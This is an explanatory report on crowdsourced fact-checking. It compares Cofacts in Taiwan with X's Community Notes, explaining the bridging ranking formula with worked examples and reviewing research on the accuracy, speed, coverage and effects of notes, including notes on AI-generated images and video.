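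Cofacts uses AI to sort messages by topic and to match images, audio and video as well as text. It also uses generative AI to comment on messages that no volunteer has answered. In *【Global Fact 11】生成式AI助力 打造更強查證聊天機器人*, a report for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, 何 (2024) tried this with a rumour that Russia had sunk a ship carrying more than 7,000 NATO soldiers. The AI analysis identified problems with the rumour's source and credibility, although the database had no fact-check of it.

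On a message with no replies, Cofacts shows readers what it calls "the AI's preliminary analysis" and says it hopes this will give them some ideas before a person checks the message. It keeps this text separate from the volunteers' replies, so people still do the fact-checking.

Some of the AI analyses are of little use. The message in one record quotes an AI analysis that apologised for being unable to see the item and then gave general advice about checking sources. In a record of an audio message, the text includes formatting instructions apparently meant for the transcription software, and the analysis advised readers twice to check the date "February 2026". These two records can't show how often the AI fails. But if it urges caution about every unanswered message, it may make people doubt true ones too.

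Cofacts describes Cofacts.ai, its newer tool for volunteers, as a chat assistant whose AI agents research claims, verify sources and help write replies. Chen reported in February 2026 that it was still in development. It could ease the shortage of editors. It differs from the AI note writers on X, which are automated accounts that draft notes for human raters to judge. Neither Chen nor the tool's documentation gives the accuracy of its drafts.

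### Messages written by AI

AI-written propaganda is already reaching Taiwan. In *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*, Jao (2026) describes a post on a Chinese content farm that still contained part of an AI prompt. The prompt was for an article in Traditional Chinese of no more than 500 words, aimed at Taiwanese readers. Somebody deleted the line within two minutes, but researchers found it in the post's editing history.

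AI-generated misinformation could weaken the chatbot's reuse of old replies, the part of Cofacts that saves the most work. The chatbot can reuse a reply only if it matches a new message to an old one that makes the same claim. Somebody with a language model can easily produce a hundred differently worded versions of a rumour, and a volunteer has to deal with each version that the chatbot fails to match. According to the founder's biography for COSCUP (2026), an open-source software conference, recent work on Cofacts has included semantic search, which compares meanings rather than exact wording. This should make rewording less effective, but Cofacts would still have to avoid attaching an old reply to a message that makes a slightly different claim.

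Chen found that Cofacts had no built-in tools for detecting AI-generated content, checking images for edits or reading file metadata, which leaves volunteers with little technical help with pictures and recordings. They can still look for the original source of a claim without knowing whether AI made the message. But Zhao and Naaman's data ended in 2021, before AI-generated messages became common, so their accuracy figures don't show how well volunteers handle such messages.

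## How Community Notes decides which notes to show

Unlike Cofacts, Community Notes shows a note to the public only once it has support from people who usually disagree. X tells contributors that this bridging system "doesn't work by majority rules". X also publishes the code and the ratings, so outside researchers can rerun the ranking and look for faults.

### From a proposed note to a displayed one

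Twitter, as X was then called, launched Community Notes in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. To join, a person needs an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record under the platform's rules. X admits applicants at random every week. Community Notes had about 800,000 contributors when an X representative described it to a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

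New contributors can rate notes but not write them. Their Rating Impact score starts at zero and rises when they rate a note early and their rating matches the status it later gets. At five points, they can start writing notes. Writers also have a Writing Impact score, which rises when their notes consistently earn good ratings, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). Twitter warned in 2022 that people whose notes repeatedly ended up as "Not Helpful" would lose points and might temporarily lose the ability to write notes.

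A new note has the status "Needs More Ratings", and only contributors can see it. They may find it in their timeline, in the Needs Your Help tab or through an alert. X uses these prompts mainly for notes on posts that it expects many people to see. Contributors rate a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". They also consider whether it cites a good source, addresses the post's claim, is easy to understand and uses neutral language.

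Only about one note in ten reaches helpful status. Since March 2025, X has waited at least 30 minutes after a note first meets the standard before showing it to the public. During the wait, contributors see a preview and add ratings. A separate statistical model estimates whether the note is likely to lose its status. If the risk looks high, X can extend the wait to 180 minutes.

Ratings keep arriving after a note appears, and X recalculates the scores every hour, so a displayed note can disappear again. Its status becomes permanent two weeks after it was written. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) tracked 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024, and found that 30.2% later lost helpful status. Once the public could see a note, the number of ratings jumped. Contributors who usually agreed with the writer became more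 favourable, and those who usually disagreed became less so. Some of this may be partisan backlash, and some may be a fairer test by a wider group of raters. X introduced the compulsory wait after the study period, so the share of notes that lose helpful status may now be lower.

### The core model

The core of the ranking is a formula that predicts how each contributor will rate each note. X counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The predicted rating that rater u gives note n is

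μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

The global mean, μ, reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater intercept, i_u, is higher for more generous raters. The note intercept, i_n, measures how helpful people find the note after accounting for the other terms.

The last term covers viewpoint. The rater factor, f_u, and the note factor, f_n, are the positions of the rater and the note on a line with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. If a note is at −0.5, a rater at −1 will probably rate it 0.5 higher than usual, and a rater at +1 will probably rate it 0.5 lower.

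X infers contributors' positions only from their ratings, without asking about their politics, so people who rate the same notes similarly end up close together. These positions are still largely political. *Two Fault Lines* cites work by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who compared them with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that they lined up with left and right.

This method, called matrix factorisation, is standard in recommender systems. A film service would use the product of the two factors to find films that suit a viewer's taste. Community Notes uses it to work out how much of a note's support comes from raters' tastes, and then ignores that part.

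To fit the model, the software looks for the values that make the following total as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors).

The global mean carries the same penalty as the intercepts. Without penalties, a note with two enthusiastic ratings could get an extreme score. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, reports about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, which means about 9 million values to estimate.

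The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so the model attributes support to viewpoint wherever it can. Suppose that 20 left-leaning raters, all at −1 on the line, call a note helpful, and that nobody on the right rates it. If these raters would normally give a note 0.2, the model has to account for an extra 0.8. The best fit under these penalties is a note intercept of 0.12 and a note factor of −0.62. The intercept stays below 0.14 however many more such raters call the note helpful.

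Only the note intercept counts as evidence of helpfulness. For a rater exactly in the middle of the line, f_u is zero and the viewpoint term disappears, so the intercept estimates how much more helpful than usual a neutral rater would find the note. In the core model, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40. Its factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which rules out very one-sided notes, and its "helpful" ratings must outnumber its "not helpful" ratings by a large enough margin.

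### Two notes with the same average rating

In this made-up example, forty people rate two notes. Thirty lean left, with a factor of −1, and ten lean right, with a factor of +1. Each of them would normally rate a note 0.2. Everyone on the left finds note A helpful, and everyone on the right finds it not helpful. On each side, half find note B helpful and half find it somewhat helpful.

| | Note A | Note B |
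|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the left | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average rating from the right | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average of all 40 ratings | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Note intercept without penalties | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Note intercept with penalties | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Note factor with penalties | −0.51 | −0.06 |
| Result | Hidden | Displayed |

The values without penalties are easy to check by hand. For note A, the left's ratings require 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 1 and the right's require 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0, so the intercept is 0.30 and the factor is −0.5. The penalties then pull the intercepts of both notes towards zero. The table holds the raters' values fixed, whereas the real system estimates them together with the notes' values.

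Note A has a high average only because three-quarters of the raters were on the side that liked it. The model corrects for that imbalance but does not require a majority on each side. Suppose 20 people from each side rate a note, and everyone on the left and half of those on the right call it helpful, while the rest call it not helpful. The intercept would be 0.45 and the factor −0.24, so the core model would display the note.

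### Why many notes stay at "Needs More Ratings"

The penalty on the note intercept also means that a note needs a certain number of ratings to be shown. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty works like adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. In the example above, a note with no political lean would need an average rating of 0.96 from 10 raters, 0.78 from 20 or 0.64 from 100. This makes it harder for a few friends to get a note displayed, but it also means that a mildly favourable rating can hurt a note. A "somewhat helpful" rating from someone who normally gives 0.2 is worth only 0.3, which is below the threshold of 0.40, so it can push a borderline note below the threshold.

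Laprevotte rebuilt the core model and found 529,847 notes that met every condition except the intercept threshold. About a third had ratings that were good enough but too few in number. Among the older notes in that group, 44% received no ratings that counted after their first day.

He also tested a different rule, which displays a note if its ratings are stronger than those of several notes X has already displayed. Applied to 857,256 notes, the rule added 35,945 that X had not displayed. Laprevotte judged their quality using ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random, and who were therefore less likely to have sought out the topic. These contributors rated the added notes helpful 86% of the time, compared with 91% for the notes X displayed. X's threshold holds back many notes that raters like almost as much as the displayed ones, but the alternative rule would also make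 it easier for a coordinated group to get a note shown.

A shortage of raters affects notes in small languages most. In *Two Fault Lines*, Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X displayed 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% overall. After adjustment for the number of ratings, the display rate for Greek notes was 11.7%. So the bridging rule itself doesn't seem to treat Greek notes worse, but too few people rate them.

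### Safeguards around the core model

X runs the core model twice. The first run uses a wide set of ratings, and the second uses only those from contributors with a good record. X's *Contributor helpfulness scores*, part of the public guide, gave the conditions as they stood in 2024. A contributor needed at least 10 ratings and a rater helpfulness score of at least 0.66. That score is

(s − 10h) / t,

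where t is the number of early ratings on notes that later became Helpful or Not Helpful, s is the number of those ratings that matched the final status, and h is the number of highly abusive notes that the contributor rated helpful. Somebody who matched the outcome on 40 of 50 notes would score 0.80 and pass. If they had also called one abusive note helpful, they would score 0.60 and fail. Only ratings from a note's first 48 hours, and from before it had a status, go into this score, so nobody can improve it by copying known results.

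People who also write notes had to meet a further condition for their ratings to count in the second run. The share of their notes that became Helpful had to be at least five times the share that became Not Helpful.

These conditions filter out careless and hostile raters, but they also reward contributors for agreeing with the eventual outcome. *Two Fault Lines* cites an argument that this pushes raters in a minority towards the majority view. If so, their ratings become less independent, and the apparent agreement between the two sides is weaker evidence.

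X (2025) added a rule that removes weak notes sooner. A note becomes Not Helpful if at least three raters on each side have rated it, neither side's average is above 0.4, and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or less.

Besides the core model, X runs similar models for regions where Community Notes is newer, for particular topics and for certain groups of contributors. Since November 2025, another model, the Gaussian scorer, has been able to approve notes with fewer ratings after the core model has scored them. In Laprevotte's reconstruction, only 59% of the notes that X displayed met both core thresholds. The additional models probably approved some of the others, but the reconstruction was also imperfect.

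### Agreement across a divide is not accuracy

The formula doesn't use the post, the note's wording or its sources. In the example above, the model would hide note A even if it accurately corrected a false claim popular on the right, and it would show note B even if it were polite but wrong.

The "Incorrect" label, which raters can attach to a note, is the closest Community Notes comes to testing whether the note is true. X looks for notes that more people than expected call incorrect, including people whose past ratings suggest they wouldn't. These notes have to meet a higher threshold to be shown, and X blocks them if the signal is strong enough. But this safeguard also depends on raters' opinions, so it can't catch a mistake that nearly everyone shares.

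Accuracy can still help a note indirectly, because raters respond to evidence. *Two Fault Lines* cites a study by Solovev and Pröllochs in which notes that linked to an outside source had 2.33 times the odds of being judged "helpful". Good evidence is most likely to decide whether a note is shown on subjects where neither side has much at stake. The next table, with figures from *Two Fault Lines*, shows how often X displayed notes on several subjects and how far their factors were from the political centre on average.

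| Subject | Average distance from the centre | Share displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 0.27 | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 0.28 | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.31 | 12.6% |
| Israel and Gaza | 0.40 | 6.3% |
| COVID and vaccines | 0.44 | 9.0% |
| Elections | 0.50 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 0.53 | 6.7% |

Notes about scams are four times as likely to appear as notes about immigration. We would expect such a gap from a rule that requires agreement between raters who usually disagree. But notes on divisive subjects may also be worse or concern matters of opinion, so the gap doesn't prove that X hides four times as many accurate notes on immigration.

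### A second line of disagreement

X uses a single factor for each rater and note, partly to avoid reading too much into small amounts of data. In *Two Fault Lines* (September 2026), two researchers at the Cyprus University of Technology tested whether one factor was enough by refitting the base model with two, using 212.9 million ratings by 1.07 million people.

Adding factors to a model never worsens its fit to the ratings it was trained on, so the researchers set aside 2% of the ratings and tested how well each model predicted them. They used a smaller set of ratings that X released in July 2026. The typical error was 0.377 with no factors, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second factor reduced the error by about a quarter as much as the first, and the third barely reduced it.

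The second factor could still have reflected the subject of a note instead of a rater's viewpoint. To check this, the researchers removed all notes about COVID and Ukraine and estimated each rater's position on both factors from eight other subjects. They then used those positions to predict ratings on the two missing subjects. The second factor reduced the prediction error by 0.064 for COVID and 0.070 for Ukraine, compared with 0.049 and 0.031 for the first factor. People's ratings on unrelated subjects therefore helped predict how they would judge these notes, beyond what their left–right position could predict.

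The researchers interpret the second factor as trust in institutions such as health agencies, mainstream news and official statistics, because notes about Ukraine and COVID lie furthest from its centre. Notes about immigration divide left from right more than any others but are close to the centre on the second factor. The interpretation is plausible but uncertain, since the researchers had no direct measure of trust, and the subjects' positions on the factor also vary somewhat by region and language. The evidence that a second factor exists is much stronger than the evidence about what it means.

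A model with only a political factor can miss other reasons for disagreement. When a note cites a health agency, for example, people who trust the agency may rate the note helpful while others rate it not helpful. If both groups include equal numbers from the left and the right, the political factor can't explain the split, so the model rates the note politically neutral and mediocre, much as it would a note that everyone found mediocre.

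X seldom shows notes that divide raters on the second factor, even when they barely divide left from right. The researchers took the fifth of notes that divided left from right the least and kept those with at least 100 ratings. X displayed 71.5% of the ones that also divided raters least on the second factor, and 11.7% of the ones that divided them most.

Adding a second factor wouldn't be enough to get these notes shown, because their intercepts are low in both versions of the model. X would also have to decide what counts as agreement. It would show fewer notes than it does now if a note had to bridge both divides, and more, including some that many people reject, if bridging either one were enough. *Two Fault Lines* leaves that choice open. Some of the hidden notes may just be poor.

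Using a single factor also limits how well the model can correct for an unbalanced crowd. In the worked example, the model allowed for the surplus of left-leaning raters because it had a number for each person's politics. It has no separate number for trust in institutions, so if trusting people are more likely to rate a note, their views can raise its intercept. The one-factor and two-factor versions produce similar intercepts, which suggests that this makes little difference on average but could matter for individual notes. The busiest 1% of raters also supplied 23% of all the ratings in the study, and the busiest 10% supplied 62%, and these people may not be typical.

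## How accurate, fast and effective Community Notes has been

The ranking formula measures agreement between raters, so researchers have to check separately whether the notes are true. Laprevotte cites a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA by Matthew Allen and colleagues, in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Vaccines divide raters sharply, but careful amateurs can check claims about them against trial results and official statistics. Notes may be less accurate on topics where good sources are harder to find.

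Chuai and colleagues cite the JAMA study as evidence that the bridging rule selects accurate notes. Showing this would require an audit that compares the accuracy of the notes X displayed with that of the notes it kept hidden. If the hidden notes were nearly as accurate, the accuracy of the displayed notes would be due to the people who wrote them rather than to the rule.

### The crowd and professionals on the same claims

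*Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (Saeed, Traub and colleagues, 2022) compared contributors with professionals using data from the early pilot. By September 2021, contributors had written 15,445 notes on 11,871 tweets. The team looked for the same claims among 76,769 published fact-checks. When software found a fact-check similar enough to a tweet, three paid workers each reviewed the ten most similar fact-checks and picked a match or none. This produced 2,208 tweets that both a contributor and a professional had checked.

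When contributors write a note, they label the post as misleading or not misleading, and the team used the majority label for each tweet. The table leaves out 415 tweets because professionals had called the matching claims uncertain or impossible to verify.

| Professionals' verdict on the claim | Crowd: misleading | Crowd: not misleading | Crowd tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not credible | 1,476 | 62 | 55 |
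| Credible or mostly credible | 170 | 16 | 14 |

The crowd agreed with the professionals on 1,492 of these 1,793 tweets, or 83%. As with Cofacts, most of the claims were false, so somebody who called every tweet misleading would have agreed with the professionals 89% of the time. The crowd agreed with the professionals on 93% of the claims that the professionals had rejected, but on only 16 of the 200 that they had found credible or mostly credible.

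Saeed and colleagues say these mismatches arose most often because a tweet made more than one claim. Some involved jokes, as when a tweet mocked Joe Biden for thinking he had come to the Senate 120 years ago. A fact-check confirmed that he had said so, and a contributor explained that he was joking, so both were right. People also seldom write notes on posts they believe, so true claims mostly got into the sample because somebody had objected to them. The study is therefore good evidence that contributors recognise claims that professionals reject, but weak evidence about how often they flag true posts.

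The raters' mistakes about sources were more worrying. For 656 notes, the team could compare the majority rating of the sources with journalists' scores for the same websites. In 238 of them (36%), most raters called the sources poor although journalists had scored them highly. Many of these notes corrected claims that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. One cited PolitiFact and the Associated Press to confirm that Biden was president, and 12 of its 14 raters called the sources unreliable. Twitter later adopted the bridging rule to limit the effect of partisan rating.

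*Truth with a Twist* (Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva, 2026) found that, on average, Community Notes didn't contain more persuasion techniques, such as loaded language, than professional fact-checks, although some researchers have suspected that amateurs write more manipulatively than journalists. The study used software to count these techniques in about 2 million notes and two collections of fact-checks. It counted them per text, which probably favoured notes because X limits them to 280 characters.

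### Reliance on professional fact-checkers

For more than 2,000 of the 2,208 tweets in Saeed and colleagues' matched sample, the professional fact-check was older than the tweet itself, because people kept repeating claims long after journalists had debunked them. Of the remaining tweets, contributors were first on 129, where they responded about ten times faster than the professionals. Professionals were first on 26, and the note and the fact-check came out on the same day for 17. The sample exaggerates how much contributors depend on professionals, since it includes only tweets with a matching fact-check.

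Another way to measure dependence on professional fact-checkers is to count how often notes cite fact-checking sites. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) did this, but two other papers quote very different figures from it. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) gives the share as one note in twenty, and higher on sensitive topics. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) gives it as around a third. The two figures probably cover different sets of notes or sources. For example, counting only dedicated fact-checking sites would give a much lower share than also counting news agencies with fact-checking desks.

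Mohammadi and colleagues found a link in 79.6% of English notes, most often to X itself, Wikipedia or YouTube. But links are an imperfect measure of how much contributors depend on professional fact-checks. A contributor may learn from a fact-check that a photograph is ten years old and then cite only the original photograph. Another may cite a fact-check in a note they could have written without it. If professional fact-checking continues to shrink, contributors will have fewer fact-checks to reuse and will have to do more slow research themselves.

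### How many misleading posts get a note

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues examined about 1.8 million notes and found that 11.5% had moved beyond "Needs More Ratings". This is higher than the share X displayed because it includes notes rated Not Helpful. Mohammadi and colleagues put the displayed share at 8.3% for the first four years, up to January 2025. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) reported in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* that this share had been falling since May 2024. It may have recovered somewhat since then, as X displayed 10.7% of the notes in Laprevotte's data (91,670 of 857,256), which were written between November 2025 and August 2026.

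Some of the hidden notes were never eligible for display, because X shows only notes that call a post misleading. Based on the counts in *Fact-check?* (2026), about 14% of the notes written in 2026 argued that a post was fine.

For readers, the share of posts that get a displayed note matters more than the share of notes that X displays. Mohammadi and colleagues found that 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note ever displayed one. Writing more notes on a post doesn't necessarily get one displayed. In August 2023, Trump posted his police mugshot with the words "Election Interference", and contributors wrote 90 notes on it, more than on any other post in the data. None had reached helpful status when the researchers wrote their paper.

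Even 13.55% overstates coverage, because it leaves out misleading posts that nobody wrote a note on. NewsGuard measured coverage more directly by starting from false claims about the November 2026 US midterm elections. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), 93.1% of the false claims had no note, and X had corrected only 13 posts. Notes about elections are among the least likely to appear, so coverage is probably better on less divisive subjects. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that X never showed 74% of the accurate notes that contributors wrote on the 2024 presidential election.

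Coverage is also worse in some languages. *Community Notes* (2025), a paper on participation across languages, found that 5.83% of Polish notes reached helpful status, compared with an average of 10.9% in languages with more than 1,000 notes. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no helpful notes.

A small group of contributors writes most of the notes. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that the busiest 10% of writers wrote 58% of all notes, and the busiest 1% wrote 28%. One account, which appears to be automated, wrote 33,186 notes about cryptocurrency scams and impersonators, about 2% of the total in Mohammadi and colleagues' data. Measured month by month, writing has become less concentrated since late 2023.

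AI programs can now draft notes, but people still have to rate them. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) therefore argue in *Community Notes Across Platforms* that the main bottleneck has moved from writing notes to evaluating them.

### Most notes arrive after most of the sharing

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that the first helpful note appeared a median of 15.3 hours after the post. The average was 65.7 hours because some notes appear on posts that are days or weeks old. Helpful notes took a median of 6.2 hours after being written to reach helpful status, so much of the delay seems to come before anyone writes the note. Notes written later also took longer to reach helpful status and were less likely to do so.

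Posts spread much faster than notes appear. Arora and colleagues cite a median delay of 18.1 hours for notes and an average of 6.25 hours for a post to collect half of its reposts. If the rate of reposting kept halving every 6.25 hours, about 87% of reposts would have happened by 18.1 hours. Similarly, Mohammadi and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Renault, Restrepo Amariles and Troussel that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience by the time its note appears.

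The median note takes about 15 hours, compared with four days for the median professional fact-check. These times aren't directly comparable, because the 15 hours run from a particular post, which may repeat an old story, while the four days run from a story's first appearance during the 2022 midterm elections. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues argue that notes are about as slow as fact-checks, which they say can take up to four days. However, Laprevotte gives four days as a median, and their comparison sets it against the average for notes, which a few very late ones inflate.

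Ordinary replies are faster than either. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2.2 million posts that found 99.3% of the misleading ones received a debunking reply within two hours. But nobody selects those replies for quality, and readers have to find them among all the others.

Laprevotte's alternative display rule, which needs fewer ratings, would save little time on a typical note. It would have shown the notes that X also displayed a median of 0.9 hours earlier. The average gain was 9.3 hours, so the rule would help more with the slowest notes.

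Reusing notes could save more, because false claims keep coming back. X already shows a note about an image or video on other posts with the same media. Arora and colleagues tested whether notes could also be reused for written claims on another social network, Bluesky. They took 340 claims from X posts with helpful notes, all from one week in May 2026, and searched for them in two weeks of Bluesky posts. They found 140 of them, in 916 matches. In 48% of the matches, the helpful note already existed when the Bluesky post went up. The team then built an automated system to attach the notes, but 27% of its matches would have put a note under a post it didn't fit.

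### Posts that take effort to check

Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, found that false posts are less likely to get a note if they are hard to check. They collected 2,250 posts about vaccines from January 2024 to June 2025, each of which at least one contributor had called misleading in a note. They then asked 382 Americans, two per post, how believable the posts were and how hard they would be to fact-check.

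X displayed a note on 9.3% of the posts that people thought easiest to check and 5.0% of those they thought hardest. When the answers for each post were averaged, the rate was 10.5% for the easiest group. It was lowest, at 4.6%, for posts that were both hard to check and believable, which were the most likely to fool people.

Contributors wrote as many notes on the hard posts as on the easy ones, but the leading note received almost 25 fewer ratings on the hardest posts than on the easiest. Most of the drop was in "helpful" ratings, and the number of "not helpful" ratings did not change significantly, so raters seem to have skipped these notes rather than objected to them.

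Wack and colleagues conclude that raters avoid effort, but they didn't observe the raters at work. Notes on hard posts also contained slightly fewer links, so some may have deserved less support. The two people who judged each post often disagreed about its difficulty, although this would tend to hide a real pattern rather than create one. The team also used an AI fact-checker to test whether the hard posts were more likely to be true, and found no significant difference.

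Contributors sensibly skip notes they can't judge, but a note needs a certain number of ratings to be shown, so skipping it helps keep it hidden. In the news-rating experiments, researchers paid people to rate assigned articles, so raters couldn't choose only the easy ones. Some of the crowds' success may have depended on this.

### Notes that disappear again

About 30% of the displayed notes in Chuai and colleagues' data later lost their helpful status and disappeared. This was more likely for notes on posts about health or politics, and for notes on posts by verified accounts or accounts with many followers. It was less likely for notes on posts about science or the economy.

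The number of ratings on notes that later disappeared jumped by about 90% as soon as X displayed them, compared with 17% for notes that stayed. Chuai and colleagues then reran the ranking without the ratings of people who usually disagreed with the note's writer. Scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared, so the team attributed the disappearances to polarised rating rather than poor notes.

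This test is inconclusive, because removing the people most likely to oppose a note will usually raise its score whether or not their objections are sound. Opponents turned against notes that cited high-quality sources, which supports the team's explanation, but the team did not check whether the notes that disappeared were accurate.

### The effect of a note on sharing

Twitter's pilot included a randomised test in which only some users saw the notes. As Wack and colleagues report, Wojcik and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw a note were less likely to agree with the misleading post and 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost it.

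A note can have a larger effect on a whole post than on one reader, because a person who doesn't repost something also keeps it from their followers. Slaughter and colleagues estimated the effect on whole posts in the journal PNAS in 2025. They used synthetic controls, which here meant comparing each post that received a note with a weighted mixture of similar posts that didn't. They found that a note reduced reposts by 46% and likes by 44% over the next 48 hours. Notes that appeared within 12 hours of the post cut reposts by about 50%, while those that appeared after 47 hours had almost no effect.

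Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024) found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts as a whole after the wide roll-out of Community Notes (*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*). Laprevotte describes the overall reduction as limited.

A rough calculation shows that these results are compatible. If 1,000 misleading posts would each get 1,000 reposts without Community Notes, the total would be a million. At the 13.55% rate above, X would display notes on 136 of the posts. If each note appears after 800 reposts and cuts the remaining 200 by 46%, it prevents 92. Across the 136 posts, that is 12,512 reposts, or about 1.3% of the million.

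The same calculation shows what would happen if X displayed notes faster, on more posts, or both.

| Reduction in all reposts | Notes appear after 80% of reposts | Notes appear at once |
|---|---|---|
| 136 of 1,000 posts get a note | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| All 1,000 posts get a note | 9.2% | 46% |

Showing the same notes immediately would make them five times as effective, but their total effect would still be only about 6% because most of the posts have no note.

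The calculation assumes that all the posts are equally popular. Contributors tend to pick posts that many people see, and if the 136 posts were three times as popular as the others, the reduction would be about 3%. But 13.6% overstates coverage, because it is a share of only the posts on which somebody wrote a note. An effect of 1% to 3% would be hard to distinguish from zero in engagement figures that rise and fall with the news, so the roll-out study does not show that notes don't work.

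Notes could also discourage people from posting falsehoods, which the calculation ignores. Mohammadi and colleagues cite evidence that people delete posts with notes more often than other posts, and that people who have received notes post less. But if the threat of a note had deterred many people, the roll-out study should have found a clearer fall.

Notes also have some unwelcome effects. In another study that Mohammadi and colleagues describe, anger in replies to a misleading post rose by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16% after a note appeared. The effects were stronger on political posts. People whose posts receive notes don't seem to lose many followers, and one analysis found that those with small accounts often gained some.

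### Trust in notes and in fact-checkers' labels

One argument for Community Notes is that people who distrust professional fact-checkers might accept a correction from other users. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs tested this in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (2024) and found that people trusted notes significantly more than simple flags marking a post as misinformation.

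According to Wack and colleagues, however, the advantage came mainly from the explanation in the note, not from greater trust in community fact-checkers. A professional label with the same explanation might therefore have earned about the same trust. Wack and colleagues also cite evidence that even short professional labels reduce both belief in false posts and willingness to share them.

Readers' trust in a note may also depend on the source it cites. Mohammadi and colleagues report that raters were less likely to find a note helpful if they saw its source as politically biased. Readers may therefore distrust a note that relies on a fact-checking organisation just as they might distrust the organisation's own label.

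## Community Notes on AI-generated images and video

Most research on Community Notes treats misleading posts as a single category. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) looked only at notes on images and video to compare AI-generated media with other misleading media.

The CONVEX dataset draws on 1,806,168 notes from January 2021 to January 2026 that called a post misleading. The researchers kept the notes that contained words such as "photo" or "footage" and downloaded the posts. This produced 66,135 pairs of a note and a post for images and 86,131 for video. A post with two notes can appear twice, and posts that had disappeared from X are missing.

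The team sorted the pairs into three categories: miscaptioned media, digitally edited media and AI-generated media. They first labelled each pair by searching the note for words such as "photoshopped" or "AI-generated". Gemma 3, an AI model from Google, then labelled the pair based on the post, its media and the note. If the two labels differed, Gemma 3 labelled the pair again with the first label added to its input, and the team used the majority of the three labels. The researchers then checked 600 pairs by hand, 100 for each category of image and each category of video.

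| | Share of images | Agreement with hand check | Share of videos | Agreement with hand check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 92% | 75.6% | 91% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 95% | 9.3% | 88% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 91% | 12.8% | 87% |

Small error rates matter here because the categories differ so much in size. If 9% of the "miscaptioned" videos are mislabeled, those videos make up nearly 7% of all the videos, which is more than half the size of the AI category. The true share of AI video could therefore be well above 12.8%. The labels also depend heavily on the notes, so a real video that a contributor wrongly called AI-generated probably ended up in the AI category.

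The number of AI-generated images in the data rose from 1,524 in 2023 to 3,822 in 2024 and 5,520 in 2025. Jumps often followed the release of new generators. For example, notes on AI images increased after OpenAI gave free users its GPT-4o image generator in April 2025, and notes on AI video increased after the releases of Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1. The timing is consistent with new generators causing the increases, but contributors may also have become quicker to suspect AI, as members of r/RealOrAI did.

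AI media were also more common among the posts that spread furthest. Chrysidis and colleagues added up each post's reposts, likes and replies and called the top 1% each month viral. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral image posts as among all image posts, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common among viral video posts. Miscaptioned media were slightly less common among viral posts than among all posts. If 16% of the images in a month were AI-generated, about a quarter of the viral ones would be. The top 1% is only about 20 image posts in an average month, so the monthly figures fluctuate, but AI media were over-represented in most months. AI posts tended to draw likes, while miscaptioned posts drew relatively more replies and reposts.

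### A slower start, then more agreement

The next table shows what happened to the notes. A "verdict" means a note moved from "Needs More Ratings" to "Helpful" or "Not Helpful".

| | Median wait for first note | Posts with at least one verdict | Helpful share of notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned images | 9.4 hours | 28.4% | 66.8% |
| Edited images | 8.5 hours | 30.4% | 70.5% |
| AI-generated images | 11.7 hours | 30.5% | 69.4% |
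| Miscaptioned videos | 9.1 hours | 29.5% | 71.1% |
| Edited videos | 9.8 hours | 29.9% | 71.2% |
| AI-generated videos | 11.3 hours | 36.2% | 81.4% |

AI-generated video took about two hours longer than miscaptioned video to receive a first note, but raters reached a verdict on the note more often, and the verdict was more often favourable. AI-generated images were just as slow to receive a first note but had little advantage afterwards, and did about as well as edited images.

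The last column must show the share of notes with a verdict that were rated helpful, not the share of all notes. Only 36% of the AI videos had any note with a verdict, and the AI videos had 1.6 notes each on average, so 81% of all their notes could not have been rated helpful. Multiplying the last two columns suggests that roughly 29% of AI videos, 21% of miscaptioned videos, 21% of AI images and 19% of miscaptioned images got a helpful note.

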